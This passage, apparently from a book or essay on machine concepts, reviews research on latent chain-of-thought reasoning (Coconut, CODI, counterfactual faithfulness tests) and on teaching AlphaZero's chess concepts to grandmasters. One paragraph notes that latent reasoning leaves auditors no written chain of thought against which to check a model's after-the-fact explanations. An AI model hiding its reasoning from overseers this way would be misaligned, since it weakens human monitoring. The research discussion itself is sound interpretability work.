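If a model's concepts aren't tied to particular words, it might also be able to work through a problem without writing the steps in words. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues tried this with a method called Coconut in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), partly because of evidence that the brain's language network is largely inactive during many reasoning tasks.

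An ordinary language model ends each run with a list of numbers, $h_t$, but the next run receives only the token chosen on the basis of that list, $x_{t+1}$, in the form of the token's own fixed list of numbers, $e(x_{t+1})$. Coconut leaves out the token and passes on $h_t$ itself:

$$\text{next input} = \begin{cases} e(x_{t+1}) & \text{when the model writes} \\ h_t & \text{when it reasons without words.} \end{cases}$$

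This is a form of latent reasoning, in which the intermediate steps stay in the model's internal numbers. In the main tests, the model took six such steps before it resumed writing text.

The main attraction of reasoning in lists of numbers instead of words is that a list can carry more information than a word. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) calls putting reasoning into words a "lossy compression". A choice among 50,000 tokens conveys at most $\log_2 50{,}000$, or about 15.6, bits, while a list of several hundred numbers can hold far more. However, a model may not use this capacity well.

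Hao and colleagues trained a small language model, GPT-2, in stages. They started with solutions whose steps people could read, then replaced the first written step with latent steps, then the first two, and so on. They tested the model on school mathematics and on ProsQA, a set of logic questions with invented words. A ProsQA question contains statements such as "Every yumpus is a rempus" and asks which of two kinds of thing somebody is. To answer, the model has to find a chain of statements that leads to one of the two kinds.

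| Method | Mathematics | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's training, with blank tokens instead of latent steps | 24.1% | 96.6% |

In mathematics, latent steps were better than none but worse than written ones. They were quicker than written steps, using about 8 tokens per question instead of 25. On ProsQA, Coconut was far more accurate than the model that wrote its steps, but the last row of the table suggests that the latent steps weren't the reason. A model with the same staged training did almost as well with only blank tokens in place of latent steps, and blank tokens pass on no results from one step to the next.

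Training depended on the written solutions. When Hao and colleagues skipped the stages and trained the model directly on latent steps, it got only 14.4% of the mathematics questions right, no better than when it answered immediately. So Coconut is evidence that a language model can solve problems without writing out some of its steps, but it had to learn those steps from written ones.

Later methods also depend on written solutions. CODI trains a model to match the internal states of another model that writes its steps, as *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) found that CODI scored 41.8% on mathematics, compared with 41.9% for a model with written steps, so the loss of accuracy isn't inevitable. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) presents a method that still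 uses written solutions in training but refines all the latent steps together rather than one after another, so there may not be a first step and a second step to read.

### Reading the latent steps

Researchers can still try to translate latent steps into words. In one ProsQA question, a character called Alex belonged to four kinds of thing, including lempuses and grimpuses, and every grimpus was a rorpus. When Hao and colleagues made the model start writing after one latent step, the most likely word was "lempus", with a probability of 0.33. After two steps it was "rorpus", with a probability of 0.87. They concluded that the model had kept several possible paths and dropped the bad ones later, whereas a model that writes out its reasoning has to choose one word at a time.

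Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in the version with blank tokens, so feeding the numbers back can't be the cause. When they removed Coconut's latent steps altogether, its accuracy on the logic questions fell only from 98.0% to 97.8%. The search that seemed visible in those steps was apparently not needed for the answers. The model did depend on the steps in mathematics, where removing them cut accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%.

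They conclude that latent steps are "hidden computation, not hidden explanation". *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) is more optimistic. It calls the steps meaningful and steerable because adjusting them in directions the researchers had identified improved the model's reasoning. This is better evidence than a translation alone because it shows that those directions affect the answer. But a direction can help steer a model without being a reason anybody could state.

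Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, applied a counterfactual test to the logic questions by changing one link so that the correct answer switched from one candidate to the other. Among questions the models had originally answered correctly, the model with written steps followed the switch 72.5% of the time, Coconut 16.6% and CODI 3.8%. At a late stage of training, Coconut was still right 97% of the time after edits that left the correct answer unchanged, so being edited was not alone enough to confuse it.

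As latent steps replaced more of the written ones during Coconut's training, its accuracy on the original questions rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, but the rate at which it followed the switch fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. It was relying less on the facts that determined the answers, presumably by using some shortcut. When Jin and colleagues postponed the move to fully latent steps, the decline also came later, which suggests that the move helped cause it. Training each latent step to match a written one made the model more responsive to the switch.

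These experiments used small models, and the results depended on the task. Jin and colleagues found that the latent steps became more important during training when the answer to a mathematics problem could be any number, rather than one of two options.

A model that reasons this way can still write a fluent explanation when a user asks, but it would do so after the fact, and an auditor would have no chain of thought to compare the explanation with.

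### Chess ideas learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without reading any text or seeing any games played by people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be found in the trained network. Players developed these concepts over centuries and passed them on largely in words, but AlphaZero learned many of them alone. This is evidence against the idea that learners must inherit abstract concepts through language, though AlphaZero needed an immense amount of practice and learned only one game.

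AlphaZero plays chess better than any person, so it may have concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find some of these concepts and teach them to grandmasters.

They started from the way AlphaZero chooses a move. It searches through possible continuations and prefers one of them. The researchers compared the preferred line of play with inferior ones it had considered. Let $z_t^+$ be the network's internal numbers after move $t$ of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ the numbers at the same point in an inferior line. They looked for a list of weights $v$ that satisfied

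$$v \cdot z_t^+ \;\ge\; v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for every move } t,$$

while keeping the sum of the weights' absolute values as small as possible, so that most of the weights would be zero. If the preferred line gains space on the board at every move, for example, $v$ might represent space. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

Schut and colleagues kept a candidate concept only if they could teach it to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the stronger version in the relevant positions. They trained the weaker version on some of these positions and tested it on others. The concept also had to fit the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in games between people. The first requirement eliminated 97.6% of the candidates and the second eliminated 27.1% of the rest, which would leave about 1.7%.

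Four grandmasters then took part, including Vladimir Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh, who have both held the world title. Each received four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. After trying to solve them, the players studied the lines that AlphaZero preferred in the same positions. Then they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. No one named or described the concepts to them at any point.

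| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from finding AlphaZero's move in 13 out of 52 puzzles (25%) to finding it in 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the spread of gains and losses implies at least 0.3, but even with the larger error the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

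The players may have learned something more general than the concepts. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might start to look for slow, strange moves in every position. Schut and colleagues accept that this is possible, but think it less likely with players who constantly search for unusual ideas. They checked this with the AI student, which improved much less when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They didn't run the same comparison with the grandmasters.

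### Whether the puzzles explained anything

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved White's bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black into pushing a pawn, then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. In one of the lines that follow, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally avoid because a queen is worth more. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), shows the resulting position with and without the pawn move. Black's king is exposed and White is better if the pawn has moved, but White is lost if it hasn't.

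These two boards explain the bishop's detour without words. They differ in one thing, and the result depends on it, as when the tenant switched on the heater and the kettle separately. The grandmaster had read AlphaZero's lines for both bishop moves and called the provocation "clever". He had earlier found none of AlphaZero's moves in puzzles for this concept, but he found two of four in a new set.

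It is less clear that the puzzles explained the *concept*, because a learner has to work out what the examples have in common. Schut and colleagues could describe this concept only roughly, as a way of exploiting an opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own position. They also say that any description of a new concept will make it sound like an old one, because words are tied to ideas that people already have. If they are right, the examples may have taught the players something that no one could yet have explained to them in words.

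The players read the lines in chess notation, which is itself a system of symbols, and they had learned much of their chess from teachers and books. Their success therefore doesn't show that someone without language could learn from the same examples. The AI student's success shows that one network can learn from another's moves without words, but the student may have learned which moves to choose without representing why they work.

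People also did much of the explaining. AlphaZero played chess, while the researchers decided what to look for and which positions to show, so its role was similar to that of Durrieu and colleagues' program for sorting photographs. The concepts also may not have been AlphaZero's real reasons. When Schut and colleagues strengthened familiar concepts inside the network, it solved more puzzles on the matching themes, so weights found in this way can affect its moves. But they reported this test for themes that people had already labelled, so it is weaker evidence about the new concepts.

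Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero during the lessons. A grandmaster who wondered why AlphaZero hadn't chosen a certain move could play it and see AlphaZero's reply. MYCIN needed a stored rule and an English template to answer that kind of question, but in chess a good reply can show what was wrong with the move.
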